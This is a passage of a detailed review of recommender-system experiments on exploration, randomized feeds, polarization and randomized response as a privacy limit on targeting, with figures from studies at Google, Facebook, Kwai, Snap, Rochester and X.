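Su and colleagues solved both problems by splitting the videos as well as the viewers. They assigned 5% of viewers and 5% of videos to each group, and viewers could see only their own group's videos. A new video in the exploration group then got as many exploratory showings as it would in a full launch, and its success could not affect the other group. They usually kept all of an uploader's videos in the same group.

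Su and colleagues ran the experiment on one of the largest short-video platforms. The comparison group's feed used no explicit exploration. The other group's feed had slots reserved for fresh and rarely watched videos, which the system nominated for their similarity to what each viewer had watched before. Once a video had received a set number of positive interactions, it left the exploration program and had to compete normally. The researchers counted only interactions after that point, so a video could not score well just because the program had promoted it.

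| Positive interactions after leaving the program | Period | Change in number of videos reaching this level |
|---|---|---|
| More than 100 | 7 days | +119.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 7 days | +58.5% |
| More than 10,000 | 3 months | +48.2% |
| More than 1 million | 3 months | +51.0% |
| More than 10 million | 3 months | +53.8% |

The roughly 50% increase at the higher levels means the program found future hits as well as videos with small audiences. The gap between the groups in the seven-day counts also widened as the experiment went on. Su and colleagues attribute this to uploaders in the exploration group making more videos that attracted an audience.

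### Do viewers benefit from a larger choice?

When more videos succeed, their creators benefit, but viewers may not notice the difference. Su and colleagues tested this by hiding a fixed random portion of the catalog from each viewer in the treatment groups for four weeks, choosing a different portion for each person. They increased the number of nominations so that the ranking model still had as many candidates to score.

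The outcome was the number of people per day who had a satisfying interaction, as predicted by a model of survey answers. This number fell in every treatment group, and it fell further when more of the catalog was missing. The loss grew over the four weeks. The number of satisfied users rose roughly linearly with the number of discoverable videos.

Su and colleagues infer that adding discoverable videos would raise satisfaction, which is plausible, but their experiment only measured the effect of removing them. The hidden videos included established favorites, while exploration adds new videos that may be close substitutes for existing ones. Su and colleagues also acknowledge that the benefit might level off once the catalog is large enough.

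A later experiment at Snap, the company behind Snapchat, raises a concern about splitting the catalog. Shen, Li and colleagues (*The Price of Isolation*, 2026) gave every group the same recommender and varied only how many creators each group could see. With 10% of viewers in each group, cutting the available creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent watching exploratory content by 12.3%. In a smaller group with 2% of viewers and 2% of creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effects on the feed as a whole were about a tenth as large.

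A small catalog contains fewer excellent matches for any one person. Shen and colleagues show that if a few matches are far better than the rest, this loss remains even when the full catalog is enormous. Google's two groups had equally small catalogs, so catalog size doesn't create a false difference between them. But each recommender had only a twentieth of the usual videos, so exploration might add more or less than 50% with the whole catalog.

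### The engagement cost at Facebook Watch

Su and colleagues say that exploration often reduces engagement in the short term, but don't report the size of the reduction at Google. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023) do give a figure in *PIE*, from an earlier experiment on Facebook Watch, Facebook's video service. They built a system that looked for creators a viewer had never interacted with but might like. It followed chains of shared audiences from creators the viewer already watched, removed low-quality creators, and used Thompson sampling to choose among the rest. A final step mixed the results into the feed so that about 6% of the videos were exploratory.

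The four-week test separately varied whether viewers saw exploratory videos and whether their recommender was trained on data from exploration, two things that normally happen together. Mahajan and colleagues kept the two training sets the same size, so any difference came from the kind of data and not the amount. The table compares three groups with a fourth that had neither the exploratory videos nor the data.

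| What the group had | Engagement | Strong creator connections | Strong connections with new creators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory videos only | −0.53% | +0.55% | +0.11% |
| Training on exploratory data only | +0.28% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Both | No significant change | +3.50% | +0.85% |

A strong creator connection means a viewer engaged with the same creator at least a certain number of times within a certain period. Facebook did not disclose the numbers.

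The exploratory slots lowered engagement by 0.53% when the platform learned nothing from them. If engagement comes evenly from all the videos in a feed, dividing 0.53% by the 6% of slots that were exploratory implies that each exploratory video earned about 9% less engagement than the video it replaced. This loss is modest because the system chose the videos carefully. If viewers had ignored the exploratory videos entirely, engagement would have fallen by about 6%.

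Most of the 3.50-percentage-point gain in creator connections appeared only when viewers had both the exploratory videos and the trained recommender. The videos alone produced 0.55 points, and training alone produced no detectable gain. The combination probably works better because a viewer's first reaction to a new creator matters much more when the recommender can follow it up with more of that creator's videos.

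This result is ambiguous evidence about feedback loops. Facebook spread its recommendations more evenly across subtopics, which is evidence against narrowing. But the recommender also helped viewers form strong connections, which are habits of watching one creator. The experiment did not measure whether viewers' tastes changed or whether they were glad of the new habit.

### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

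More recent deployments mostly report small gains, but few of them isolate the effect of exploration, and none uses uniformly random slots.

YouTube has tried varying recommendations by predicted intent. *Beyond Item Dissimilarities* (Wang, Soldo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that estimates whether a visitor currently wants familiar or unfamiliar channels and arranges the page to cover both. Once the system places a video from an unfamiliar channel, it lowers its estimate that the visitor wants another, on the assumption that the first one failed to appeal. This rule is fixed and involves no randomness. As Wang and colleagues strengthened it, variety kept rising and predicted relevance kept falling, but the number of daily users peaked at a middle setting. A platform that maximizes daily users therefore has a reason to add variety only up to that point.

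In Brazil, the short-video app Kwai tested separate quotas for new videos, videos that people might share and videos that they might watch for a long time. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that over seven days, usage time rose and new videos got more exposure. Because all three quotas started together, the extra usage may have come from the quotas for sharing and long watch time. *NEXT* (2026) describes a system that suggests logical next videos on a platform with about 100 million users, using a vision-language model, which processes both images and text. The system increased watch time and the number of distinct videos that people saw.

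| Deployment | Change in variety or new content | Change in use |
|---|---|---|
| Taobao, random candidates | Newly encountered categories +0.12% (not significant) | Video views −0.17% (not significant) |
| Taobao, high-scoring unseen candidates | Newly encountered categories +3.47% | Video views +0.36% (not significant) |
| YouTube, variety by intent | More topics per user | Daily users +0.05%, enjoyment measure +0.09% |
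| Kwai Brazil, quotas | Exposure for new videos +2.09% | Usage time +0.37% |
| *NEXT*, reasoning about content | Distinct videos shown +0.51% | Watch time +0.53% |

Companies have more reason to publish successful systems than failed ones, so these figures probably make exploration look better for engagement than it usually is. They are still evidence that a platform can add some variety without losing engagement when it predicts which unfamiliar videos people will like. A safeguard that needs unpredictable choices would have to give up at least part of the benefit of those predictions.

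### The sleep-reminder experiment

A Chinese short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users ran a campaign to reduce late-night use, but Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) found in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* that late-night use went up. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

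The campaign ran from April 29 to May 6, 2022. A random tenth of all users formed the treatment group, and the rest served as controls. Luo and colleagues analyzed 100,000 people from each group who were active on the first day. When someone in the treatment group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender added a small constant to the score of every reminder video, which made a reminder more likely to appear in the feed but did not guarantee it. Each user's boost stopped after they received one reminder.

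The boost directly changed very little of the feed. People on this platform receive about 400 recommendations a day, so the boost altered at most one in 400 on the day a reminder appeared and about one in 3,200 over the eight-day campaign. Only about 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group, where a reminder could still appear if its ordinary score was high enough.

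During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group than in the control group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include people in the treatment group who saw no reminder, so if the reminders caused the entire difference, their effect on the people who saw one because of the boost must have been much larger. Luo and colleagues estimate that it was a 93% increase in late-night use. However, they calculate that percentage from the average for all users without a reminder, and about a third of the sample never opened the app at night. People who received a boosted reminder were already up at night, so the increase over their own usual level was probably smaller than 93%.

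The difference outlasted the campaign. In weekly data, late-night use in the treatment group was 13.8% higher in the campaign week, 6.9% higher the following week and still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Total use stayed 0.8% to 1.0% higher for six weeks and then became indistinguishable from the control group's. The evidence is strong throughout for late-night use but weaker for total use, where the difference was significant only at the 10% level in three of the six weeks.

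### Hidden demand and a threshold for learning

Luo and colleagues believe the campaign worked as forced exploration. They think the recommender had underestimated some people's interest in celebrities and related entertainment. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it had little data to correct the estimate. The reminder got a reaction that the ordinary feed would not have produced, which the recommender then used to choose later videos.

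Their formal model adds a threshold. The platform has an estimate m of the share of celebrity content that would suit a viewer best, and it sets the feed to match. New data point towards the true value θ, and the platform moves its estimate to

(1 − ω)m + ωθ,

where ω is larger when the data are more informative. Because updating has costs, the platform changes the feed only if the estimate has moved by more than some amount Δ.

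Suppose the current share is 2%, the best share is 6%, and Δ is 1 percentage point. Ordinary viewing includes so few celebrity videos that ω is only 0.1. The estimate moves to 2.4%, a change smaller than Δ, so the feed stays the same. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 4%, so the platform doubles the share of celebrity videos and keeps it there after the campaign ends. In the model, people watch more as the feed gets closer to what suits them, so viewing stays higher too.

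The feed itself changed, as this account predicts. In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos made up a 3.9% larger share of recommendations in the treatment group than in the control group, and anime a 2.5% larger one. Books lost 2.4% of their share and current affairs 1.3%. Across 38 categories, those that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

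### Other explanations

Novelty could explain why people stayed on the app after an unusual video, but its effect should fade quickly and would not obviously change what the platform recommends two months later. Luo and colleagues make the same argument against the idea that the reminders simply persuaded people to enjoy late-night viewing or drew their attention to it.

The appeal of the celebrities is harder to rule out as an explanation. The reminders may have worked as advertising that made people want more entertainment, so the recommender may have been responding to a new taste rather than discovering an existing one. To test this, Luo and colleagues looked at how often people watched the videos they received. If the reminders had advertised celebrity content, this rate should have risen more in categories related to celebrities. It rose in nearly all categories, and the increase was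 not significantly larger in the celebrity-related ones. They conclude that the recommender had become better at choosing videos within each category. The comparison is suggestive, but the lack of a significant difference does not show that there was no difference.

The reminders might also have made people like the platform more in general. If so, people should have watched more live streams, which the short-video recommender does not control, but live-stream viewing did not change. Luo and colleagues still say they cannot fully rule out this explanation.

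Another check gives only weak support to the idea that the recommender learned about hidden demand. If it did, the campaign should have had the most effect on people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The platform already knew that the heaviest recipients liked it, and most of the lightest recipients probably didn't. Celebrity content rose most in the middle groups, by 1.1% and 1.7%, compared with about zero for the heaviest recipients, but none of the differences between the groups was statistically significant.

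Spillovers between the groups would probably make the estimate smaller than the true effect. The platform trains on everyone's data, so reactions from the treatment group could change the control group's feeds in the same direction and shrink the measured difference. Since only 10% of users were in the treatment group, this bias is probably small.

The treatment was also limited to the intended users. Among people who never opened the app at night during the campaign, the two groups received reminders at nearly the same rate and used the app equally. Among those who had not used it at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use fell by about 2% in the treatment group. This was the campaign's aim, but the evidence for the fall is weak.

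Two doubts remain about the proposed mechanism. Learning shared by all users would have changed the control group's feeds as well, so the difference between the groups must come mainly from individual profiles, each of which gained only one boosted video. One reaction could start a chain in which the recommender shows a few more celebrity videos and learns from each, but Luo and colleagues did not trace such chains.

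The second doubt is that the reminders may have kept people up for some other reason, and that people may watch more gaming and anime late at night. The daily mix of videos would then shift even if the recommender had learned nothing about celebrities, and a habit of staying up could sustain the shift for weeks. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat people's existing viewing patterns, not reshape them. However, their category figures cover whole days, so readers cannot use them to distinguish a change in taste from a change in viewing hours.

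A design like Facebook's could have settled much of this. The platform could have kept some people's reactions to the reminders out of all the data the recommender learned from. If those people's late-night use had still stayed high, learning could not have been the main cause. Without such a group, forced exploration is a reasonable but unproven explanation of the results.

We also can't learn much from the experiment about how large an effect random videos would have. The platform chose the reminders and recruited popular performers to make them. A randomly drawn video would usually get a weaker reaction than these did and reveal less about the viewer. But daily exploration gives the recommender many more chances to find something the viewer can't resist.

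### Wider feeds and stronger targeting

Exploration works against narrowing by showing people videos that the recommender would otherwise leave out and by correcting the model's false assumptions about what they like. However, the corrected model also determines the rest of the feed, and exploration doesn't limit how strongly that part favors the top-scoring videos.

Another Google experiment showed that data from exploratory recommendations can improve feeds that do not explore. Su and colleagues trained one model only on data from viewers whose feed used Thompson sampling, and another only on data from viewers whose feed did not explore. They used each model in a recommender with no exploration. The model trained on exploratory data led to higher user satisfaction, and its advantage kept growing over three months. A platform could therefore show exploratory recommendations to a small group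 of people and use the resulting data to make more accurate recommendations to everyone else.

A rough calculation shows when the second effect outweighs the first. Suppose exploratory slots make up a fraction e of the feed and do no steering, while better data make each of the other slots more influential by a fraction g. Compared with a feed that doesn't explore, the total influence is

(1 − e)(1 + g).

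With e = 6%, as at Facebook, the total rises if g is above 6.4%. Training on exploratory data raised engagement there by only 0.28%. If engagement is a fair guide to influence, the exploratory slots reduced Facebook's total influence on viewers. In the sleep-reminder experiment, e was at most 0.25%, so improving the rest of the feed by just over 0.25% would be enough to raise the total. Total use rose by 2.18%.

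Engagement is an imperfect measure of steering, since people may use an app more because it serves them better. None of these experiments measured steering directly or tested whether people's preferences or political beliefs had changed. Luo and colleagues note that their results do not establish the effect on well-being. The people who stayed up later after a reminder to go to bed may not have benefited from a feed that better matched their tastes. In simulations of drifting preferences, more accurate knowledge of a viewer's interests made those interests become extreme faster.

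### Keeping exploratory data out of training

A platform could show exploratory videos and never train on the reactions. The group in Facebook's test that worked this way had the worst commercial result of the four. Engagement fell by 0.53%, and most of the gain in creator connections disappeared. A company that explores in order to learn would have little reason to keep exploring if it couldn't train on the reactions, so a rule against such training would probably need outside pressure or a firm commitment to protecting users.

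Viewers would keep part of the benefit, because they would still come across unfamiliar videos and could search for more or follow the people who made them. Uploaders would still get some early viewers. But the recommender's errors would remain. If it had underrated a viewer's interest in football, football would keep appearing only in the exploratory slots. The platform would also lose the data it needs to correct its training for the effects of earlier recommendations.

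The rule would also be hard to enforce. Removing reactions to exploratory videos from the training data does not necessarily remove them from the viewing history the trained model uses to score videos. Likes and follows that began with an exploratory video can also reach the model later through ordinary viewing. A strict separation would have to cover the person's profile as well as the training data.

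An option with smaller drawbacks is to use exploratory data only for measurement. At Netflix, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Raw Engagement*, describe a system that makes some choices at random and records the probability of each one. They use these records to estimate how much engagement Netflix would lose if it removed a row of titles from the home page. Across 11 experiments in which Netflix removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the measured losses. Netflix also uses what it learns to shape its recommendations, so it does not limit the data to measurement, but the method does not require this feedback.

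Records like these could help detect steering. Suppose a platform shows each viewer a few videos drawn at random from a fixed set, and one viewer becomes more likely every month to watch the gambling videos among them. Better targeting cannot explain the trend, because the platform did not target those videos. Comparing viewers under different recommenders would show whether the feed was responsible. This method requires truly random draws with known probabilities, which most of the exploratory systems described here do not provide.

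A platform could also use the reactions to learn about videos but not about individuals. If many people finish an obscure football video, the platform could raise its general estimate of that video's quality without adding football to anyone's profile. This would preserve much of what Google's program achieved for neglected videos. It would also block the process by which, according to Luo and colleagues, one reminder changed a person's feed for weeks. But the platform would probably lose personalized follow-up recommendations, which seem to have produced most of the new creator connections at Facebook. None of these companies has reported testing such a rule.

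## A randomized social feed and people's beliefs

The video-platform experiments measured what people watched rather than what they believed. Proma, Baten and colleagues studied beliefs on a small simulated network at the University of Rochester in *Exploring the Role of Randomization on Belief Rigidity in Online Social Networks* (2024). They asked whether seeing random people's opinions makes participants more willing to revise their own and leads them to follow a wider range of people.

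### How a round worked

The 163 participants, all in the United States, took part in ten batches. Each batch spent about an hour online together. Five batches, with 82 people in total, had a feed of similar peers, and the other five, with 81 people, had a randomized feed. Over five rounds, participants considered five statements about spending money to limit climate change. Each round had three stages:

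1. Participants rated the statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree) and wrote a short reason.
2. They read the ratings and reasons of three peers, saw their own first rating again, and rated the statement a second time.
3. They saw responses from six peers and chose three to follow.

From the second round on, people in the similar condition saw the three peers they had chosen to follow, and the system recommended new peers whose ratings were closest to their own. People in the randomized condition saw only one of the peers they had followed, plus two drawn at random from everyone they had not followed. The system also recommended new peers to them at random.

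This is far more randomness than the video platforms used. A batch had about 16 people, so each participant had 15 possible peers, and a fully random feed would show each of them 20% of the time. In the similar condition, a followed peer appeared every time, five times the random rate. In the randomized condition, a followed peer appeared about a third of the time, if the one remaining slot was equally likely to go to any of the three followed peers. That capped a peer's exposure at about 1.7 times the random rate, but the cap limited the participants' own choices as much as the recommender's. Participants had to like or dislike every response, but Proma and colleagues don't compare these ratings between the two feeds, so we don't know whether participants found the randomized feed less satisfying.

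Proma and colleagues measured belief change as a participant's second rating minus the first. To measure how far the views in a participant's network were from the participant's own, they averaged the gaps between the participant's second rating and the peers' first ratings. Someone who ends at 4 and follows peers who started at 3, 5 and 6 has an average distance of (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or 1.33 points.

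### What the random feed changed

Participants changed their ratings 22.86% of the time with similar peers and 27.36% of the time with random ones. The difference is not statistically significant. With roughly 400 ratings in each condition, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 percentage points fewer changes with random peers to 10.5 points more, and the real uncertainty is larger because each person contributed several ratings. The experiment doesn't show that the random feed made beliefs less rigid, but it was too small to rule out a worthwhile effect.

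In both conditions, people whose peers disagreed with them tended to move toward those peers. The correlation between the size of the disagreement and the change in rating was 0.338 with similar peers and 0.310 with random ones. Proma and colleagues take this as evidence of peer influence, which is plausible but probably overstated. Both the disagreement and the change are measured from the first rating, so a careless first answer can produce the same pattern. If someone whose real view is 4 clicks 6 by mistake and the peers average 4, correcting the mistake looks like moving two points toward the peers. A group that rated each statement twice without seeing any peers would have shown how much of the correlation comes from such corrections.

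The clearest difference was in whom people followed. In the randomized condition, they followed peers whose ratings differed from their own by 1.546 points on average, compared with 1.201 points in the similar condition. They still preferred people who agreed with them, since the peers they didn't follow in the randomized condition differed by 2.098 points. In the similar condition, the peers they didn't follow differed by only 1.226 points, because nearly everyone they could choose from held similar views.

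People could follow peers with more distant beliefs without any change in attitude, although Proma and colleagues interpret this as greater openness. For example, a person at 4 on the belief scale might always follow the three peers with the closest beliefs. If the six peers on offer are at 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 and 5, the average distance between the person and those followed is zero. If the six are at 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 and 6, the same habit gives an average distance of 1.33.

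As a rough estimate from the published averages, participants' choices undid a little over two-fifths of the extra variety that the random feed supplied. If everyone followed three of the six peers, the average peer on offer was 1.82 points away in the randomized condition and 1.21 in the similar one, a gap of 0.61. Among the peers people actually followed, the gap was 0.35. Participants also preferred familiar reasoning about equally strongly in both conditions. On a measure of text similarity, the reasons given by peers they followed scored about 0.05 closer to their own than the reasons given by peers they didn't follow.

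One difference in the revision stage was significant. The statement "I did not change my mind" appeared in 83.90% of responses with similar peers and 75.88% with random peers. Proma and colleagues suggest that people who saw a wider range of views were more aware of changing their own. This awareness could matter for a safeguard because people can resist an influence more easily when they notice it, but the finding needs replication in a larger sample.

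### The university's announcement

Proma makes stronger claims in the University of Rochester's *Your social media feed is built to agree with you*, a news release from early in the paper's journal publication. Proma says that with more randomization, "this feedback loop weakens" and users "become more open to differing views." The lab's page, ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?*, contains the same claims.

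The results don't establish either one. They pool the five rounds, so they don't show whether any loop weakened as the rounds went on. The evidence for openness is the wider following, which more varied recommendations would produce on their own.

Both announcements concern the version that *IEEE Transactions on Affective Computing* accepted, and both refer to "a series of experiments". However, the university gives the same number of participants as the 2024 preprint (163), and neither announcement reports a new result. The accepted version is probably based on the same experiment, with "series" referring to its batches or rounds.

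### Larger experiments

*Consensus or conflict?*, a review of 60 articles, reports that simulations tend to find more polarization from recommenders than experiments with real users do. Three large experiments are a better guide to what happens outside a simulation. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) lowered the ranking of all Facebook content from friends, pages and groups that shared a user's politics. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a video site resembling YouTube and varied how one-sided its recommendations were. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid users of X, formerly Twitter, to use either its personalized feed or a chronological one.

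All three studies assigned people to feeds at random, but none of the feeds chose its content at random. The studies therefore provide evidence about changing the mix of views people see, and only indirect evidence about adding randomness to a feed.

| Experiment | People | Duration | Change in the feed | Effect on political views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proma and colleagues | 163 | About an hour | Random peers instead of similar ones | No significant difference in how often ratings changed |
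| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 | Three months | Like-minded sources cut from 53.7% to 36.2% of views | None detected on eight measures |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 recruited for four experiments | About 23 minutes | One-sided recommendations instead of balanced ones | Mostly none; two shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, personalized feed switched on | 1,206 of 4,965 | Seven weeks | Personalized feed instead of chronological | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
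| Gauthier and colleagues, personalized feed switched off | 3,759 of 4,965 | Seven weeks | Chronological feed instead of personalized | None detected |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. A simple comparison of two groups of about 80 people, as at Rochester, can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.44 standard deviations. Repeated ratings lower that threshold somewhat, but the Rochester study could easily have missed an effect the size of the one on X.

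The Facebook experiment was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each of the eight measures, which included hostility toward the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. But of the 17.5 percentage points that like-minded sources lost, only about 7 went to sources from the other side, while about 10 went to sources that were neither. Users also partly compensated, as they did at Rochester. They became more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw and less likely to react to opposing ones.

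Nyhan and colleagues offer several reasons for the lack of an effect. Political posts made up only about 7% of what the median US user saw, and people also got information from television, friends and other sources. The experiment took place around the 2020 presidential election, when many people had already made up their minds. It also couldn't undo any effects of people's earlier years on Facebook.

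Gauthier and colleagues found evidence for this last possibility on X. Turning on the personalized feed moved people's policy priorities and views on current events to the right, but did not measurably change their party loyalty or hostility toward the other party. Turning it off did not reverse these shifts. The personalized feed promoted conservative posts, and after seven weeks 11.7% of people who had switched to it followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed with the chronological feed. People kept following such accounts after the personalized feed was turned off, so the accounts' posts still appeared in the chronological feed.

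A platform that treats its chronological feed as the neutral reference distribution would therefore be using one that its own recommender had already changed. Randomly reordering posts from followed accounts would have the same problem. To avoid it, the platform would need to include some posts from accounts a person doesn't follow, as the Rochester system did. A safeguard would also probably do more good if it started when a person joined.

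### When one video leads to the next

The YouTube experiments provide some evidence that a more balanced feed can interrupt a feedback loop. In the first three, participants watched an assigned video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose up to four more. After each video, a balanced system recommended two videos from each side, while a one-sided system recommended three that matched the previous video and one that opposed it. Liu and colleagues measured participants' policy views before and after they watched the videos.

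Only two comparisons found a significant effect, even though the experiments could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 points. Both were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. One-sided recommendations moved conservatives 0.03 points to the right, and moved moderates 0.05 points to the right if their opening video was conservative.

The opening video had a larger effect. Among moderates with one-sided recommendations, those who started with a conservative video went on to choose fewer liberal videos than those who started with a liberal one, and ended up with slightly more conservative views. With balanced recommendations, the opening video had no detectable effect on later choices or views. Liu and colleagues tested the two feeds separately, so the difference between them is less certain than these results suggest. Still, we would expect this pattern if balanced recommendations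 kept an early influence from reinforcing itself.

A fourth experiment assigned people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at the same level, though moderates again moved toward the side they were shown. None of these experiments measured the effect of months of viewing. Haroon and colleagues, whom Liu and colleagues cite, followed more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users over a longer period and increased their consumption of balanced news, and also found no detectable change in attitudes.

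### Is adding variety a form of steering?

A feed is steering a climate skeptic's beliefs if it shows them posts in favor of climate spending to make them less skeptical, even if the posts are accurate and the aim is good. The same applies to showing people opposing views to reduce polarization.

*Following news on social media boosts knowledge, belief accuracy and trust* describes a field experiment in France and Germany that asked people to follow two reliable, nonpartisan news accounts on Instagram or WhatsApp for two weeks. All three outcomes in the title improved. The researchers had picked the accounts for their quality, and two accounts drawn at random would probably have taught people much less.

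But the effects of exposure to opposing views are hard to predict. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* describes an experiment in which Bail and colleagues paid American partisans to follow accounts from the other side, and Republicans became more polarized. Proma and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Levy found that news from the other side reduced hostility between partisans on Facebook. A platform that selects opposing posts to moderate people's views could therefore make some people more polarized. If it corrected for this by learning which posts change which people's minds, it would be building a system for persuasion.

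Random selection avoids that step, because the system doesn't need to estimate a person's politics or predict how they will react. But it doesn't guarantee balance. If a site draws four videos at random from a catalog split evenly between two sides, it shows two from each side only 37.5% of the time. Half the time the split is three to one, and one time in eight all four come from the same side. A fixed rule can guarantee two from each side, but someone has to decide what the sides are and which videos belong to them.

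A random draw also reflects the views of whoever is in the pool. At Rochester, the average first rating was 3.91, above the neutral point of 3, so most participants supported climate spending. Random peers would average almost three points above a skeptic who gave a rating of 1, but only about one point below a supporter who gave a 5. If people move toward their peers' views, a random feed shifts everyone toward the local majority, and it shifts skeptics the most. Carroll and colleagues used a random feed in their simulations as a baseline for how people would change without any influence, which is therefore questionable.

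Proma and colleagues ask whether randomized recommendations can "convince people to be more open". A designer who adopts a randomized feed for that reason is still steering people through the policy as a whole, because the designer can predict its average effect. Randomness prevents the designer from choosing a particular message for its effect on a particular person. The designer still controls which posts are in the pool, how much of the feed is random and who receives it.

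A platform could limit that remaining control by fixing the pool and the random share in advance and using the same ones for everyone. If it gave a larger random share to people whose opinions it wanted to shift, it would be steering them with the pool's average opinion. Judging the policy by how often people change their minds would also encourage steering, because someone who abandons a well-supported belief because strangers disagree would count as less rigid.

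## Randomized response and limits on personalization

Besides randomizing what people see, a platform can add randomness to what their devices report about them. This method, called randomized response, prevents the platform from reliably telling who would be most susceptible to a particular message. It puts a mathematical limit on how differently the platform can treat two people.

### Warner's survey method

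Randomized response began as a way to survey people on sensitive subjects, about which many lie or refuse to answer. In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed giving each person a spinner that points to group A with probability p and otherwise to group B. The person spins it out of the interviewer's sight and says only whether it points to their own group. The interviewer doesn't know where the spinner pointed, so neither answer reveals the person's group for certain.

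Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova (2014), in *RAPPOR*, describe a version with coins. The person secretly flips a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the person flips again and lets the second coin decide between "yes" and "no". If π is the true share of people who should answer "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is

Y = π/2 + 1/4.

Solving for π gives the estimate 2(Y − 1/4). If 40% of people say "yes", for example, the estimated true share is 30%.

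The noise requires a larger sample. Warner calculates that if half the population belongs to the group and 75% of answers are true, a randomized survey needs about 400 people to be as precise as a survey of 100 people who all answer a direct question honestly. But people often don't answer direct questions honestly. Suppose 60% of people belong to the group and one in ten of them denies it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and a spinner that produces true answers 70% of the time, the randomized survey's mean squared error is only 40% of the direct survey's. This assumes that the spinner makes everyone honest, which Warner says only experience can show.

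The coins give each person a measurable amount of protection. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 75%, while someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 25%. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from the first person as from the second, and the ratio is reversed for "no".

Local differential privacy turns this ratio into a general guarantee. As Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2020), in *Local Differential Privacy and Its Applications*, define it, a method provides the guarantee at level ε if, for any two true answers v and v′ and any set S of possible reports,

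P(report in S | v) ≤ e^ε × P(report in S | v′).

In the coin version, e^ε is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The guarantee is "local" because each person's device adds the noise before sending anything, so the person doesn't have to trust the company with the true answer.

### From privacy to limited targeting

The same guarantee limits steering. Suppose a platform chooses its output a using only the noisy report r. Adding up over all possible reports, the chance that a person with true answer v gets output a is

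P(a | v) = Σ P(a | r) P(r | v) ≤ e^ε × Σ P(a | r) P(r | v′) = e^ε × P(a | v′).

Any output is therefore at most e^ε times as likely for one kind of user as for another. This holds whatever algorithm the platform uses, because no processing of the report can recover the information the noise removed. Quantilizers have a similar limit, but it is relative to an output's probability under a reference distribution rather than its probability for another user.

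Suppose each phone uses the coin method to report whether its owner is vulnerable to gambling ads. The platform shows a casino ad to a share s of the people with "yes" reports and a share t of those with "no" reports. The ad reaches 0.75s + 0.25t of vulnerable users and 0.25s + 0.75t of the rest. The gap between the two groups is 0.5(s − t), which is largest when the platform shows the ad to everyone with a "yes" report and nobody else. Even then, the ad reaches 75% of vulnerable users and 25% of the rest. With exact information, the platform could reach every vulnerable user and nobody else.

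How much randomized response protects people depends on the platform's incentives. If 50,000 of a million users are vulnerable, the best targeting rule is to show the ad to everyone who reported "yes", which reaches 37,500 vulnerable users and 237,500 others. Suppose the platform earns money for each vulnerable user who sees the ad and loses money for each other user who does. Targeting the "yes" reports is then profitable only if the gain per vulnerable user is more than 6.3 times the loss per other user. Below that ratio, the noise makes the ad unprofitable and protects everyone. Above a ratio of 57, the platform profits most by showing the ad to everyone, including those who reported "no", so the noise protects nobody and exposes 950,000 people who would not have seen the ad under exact targeting.

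The noise limits helpful targeting by the same amount. A message offering treatment for gambling addiction would reach only 75% of the people who need it, unless the platform showed it more widely.

### Pressure on everyone alike

Randomized response doesn't limit pressure that a platform applies to everyone alike. If every user gets a casino ad every day, a vulnerable person is exactly as likely to get it as anyone else, which satisfies the guarantee even at ε = 0. The guarantee does limit how often anyone gets an output to e^ε times the average user's rate, but the platform sets that average.

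The method even preserves much of what a platform needs to know for this kind of steering. Suppose a company tests two notification designs on 10 million people each, and every phone uses the coin-flip method to report whether its owner stayed up past midnight. Most of the noise cancels out in groups this large, so the company can measure the difference between the designs to within about 0.1 percentage points. It can then send everyone the design that keeps more people awake.

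With randomized response, small groups are harder to study than large ones. Google used RAPPOR, a system that Erlingsson and colleagues built on randomized response, to find out which homepages malicious software was setting in the Chrome browser. About 14 million people who had agreed to share usage statistics sent reports each day. Even so, Google could detect a homepage only if more than about 14,000 of them had it. This kind of noise can therefore keep a platform from learning what works on a rare type of person.

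### Averaging out the noise

If a phone flips new coins every time it answers the same question, the platform can recover the true answer by taking the majority. Each report is right with probability 0.75, so the majority of 11 reports is right with probability

Σ C(11, k) × 0.75^k × 0.25^(11−k), for k from 6 to 11,

or about 97%. The casino ad can then reach 97% of vulnerable users and only 3% of the rest. In an example from Erlingsson and colleagues, 75 of one person's 100 reports are "yes". If "yes" and "no" were equally likely at the start, the chance that the true answer is "no" is now about 1 in 7 × 10²³.

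Yang and colleagues give the general rule that the epsilons of independent reports add up. Eleven coin reports have a total ε of about 12.1, so some outputs could be up to 3¹¹, or 177,147, times as likely for one person as for another. An app that reports every day would reach a reasonable limit on total ε within a week or two.

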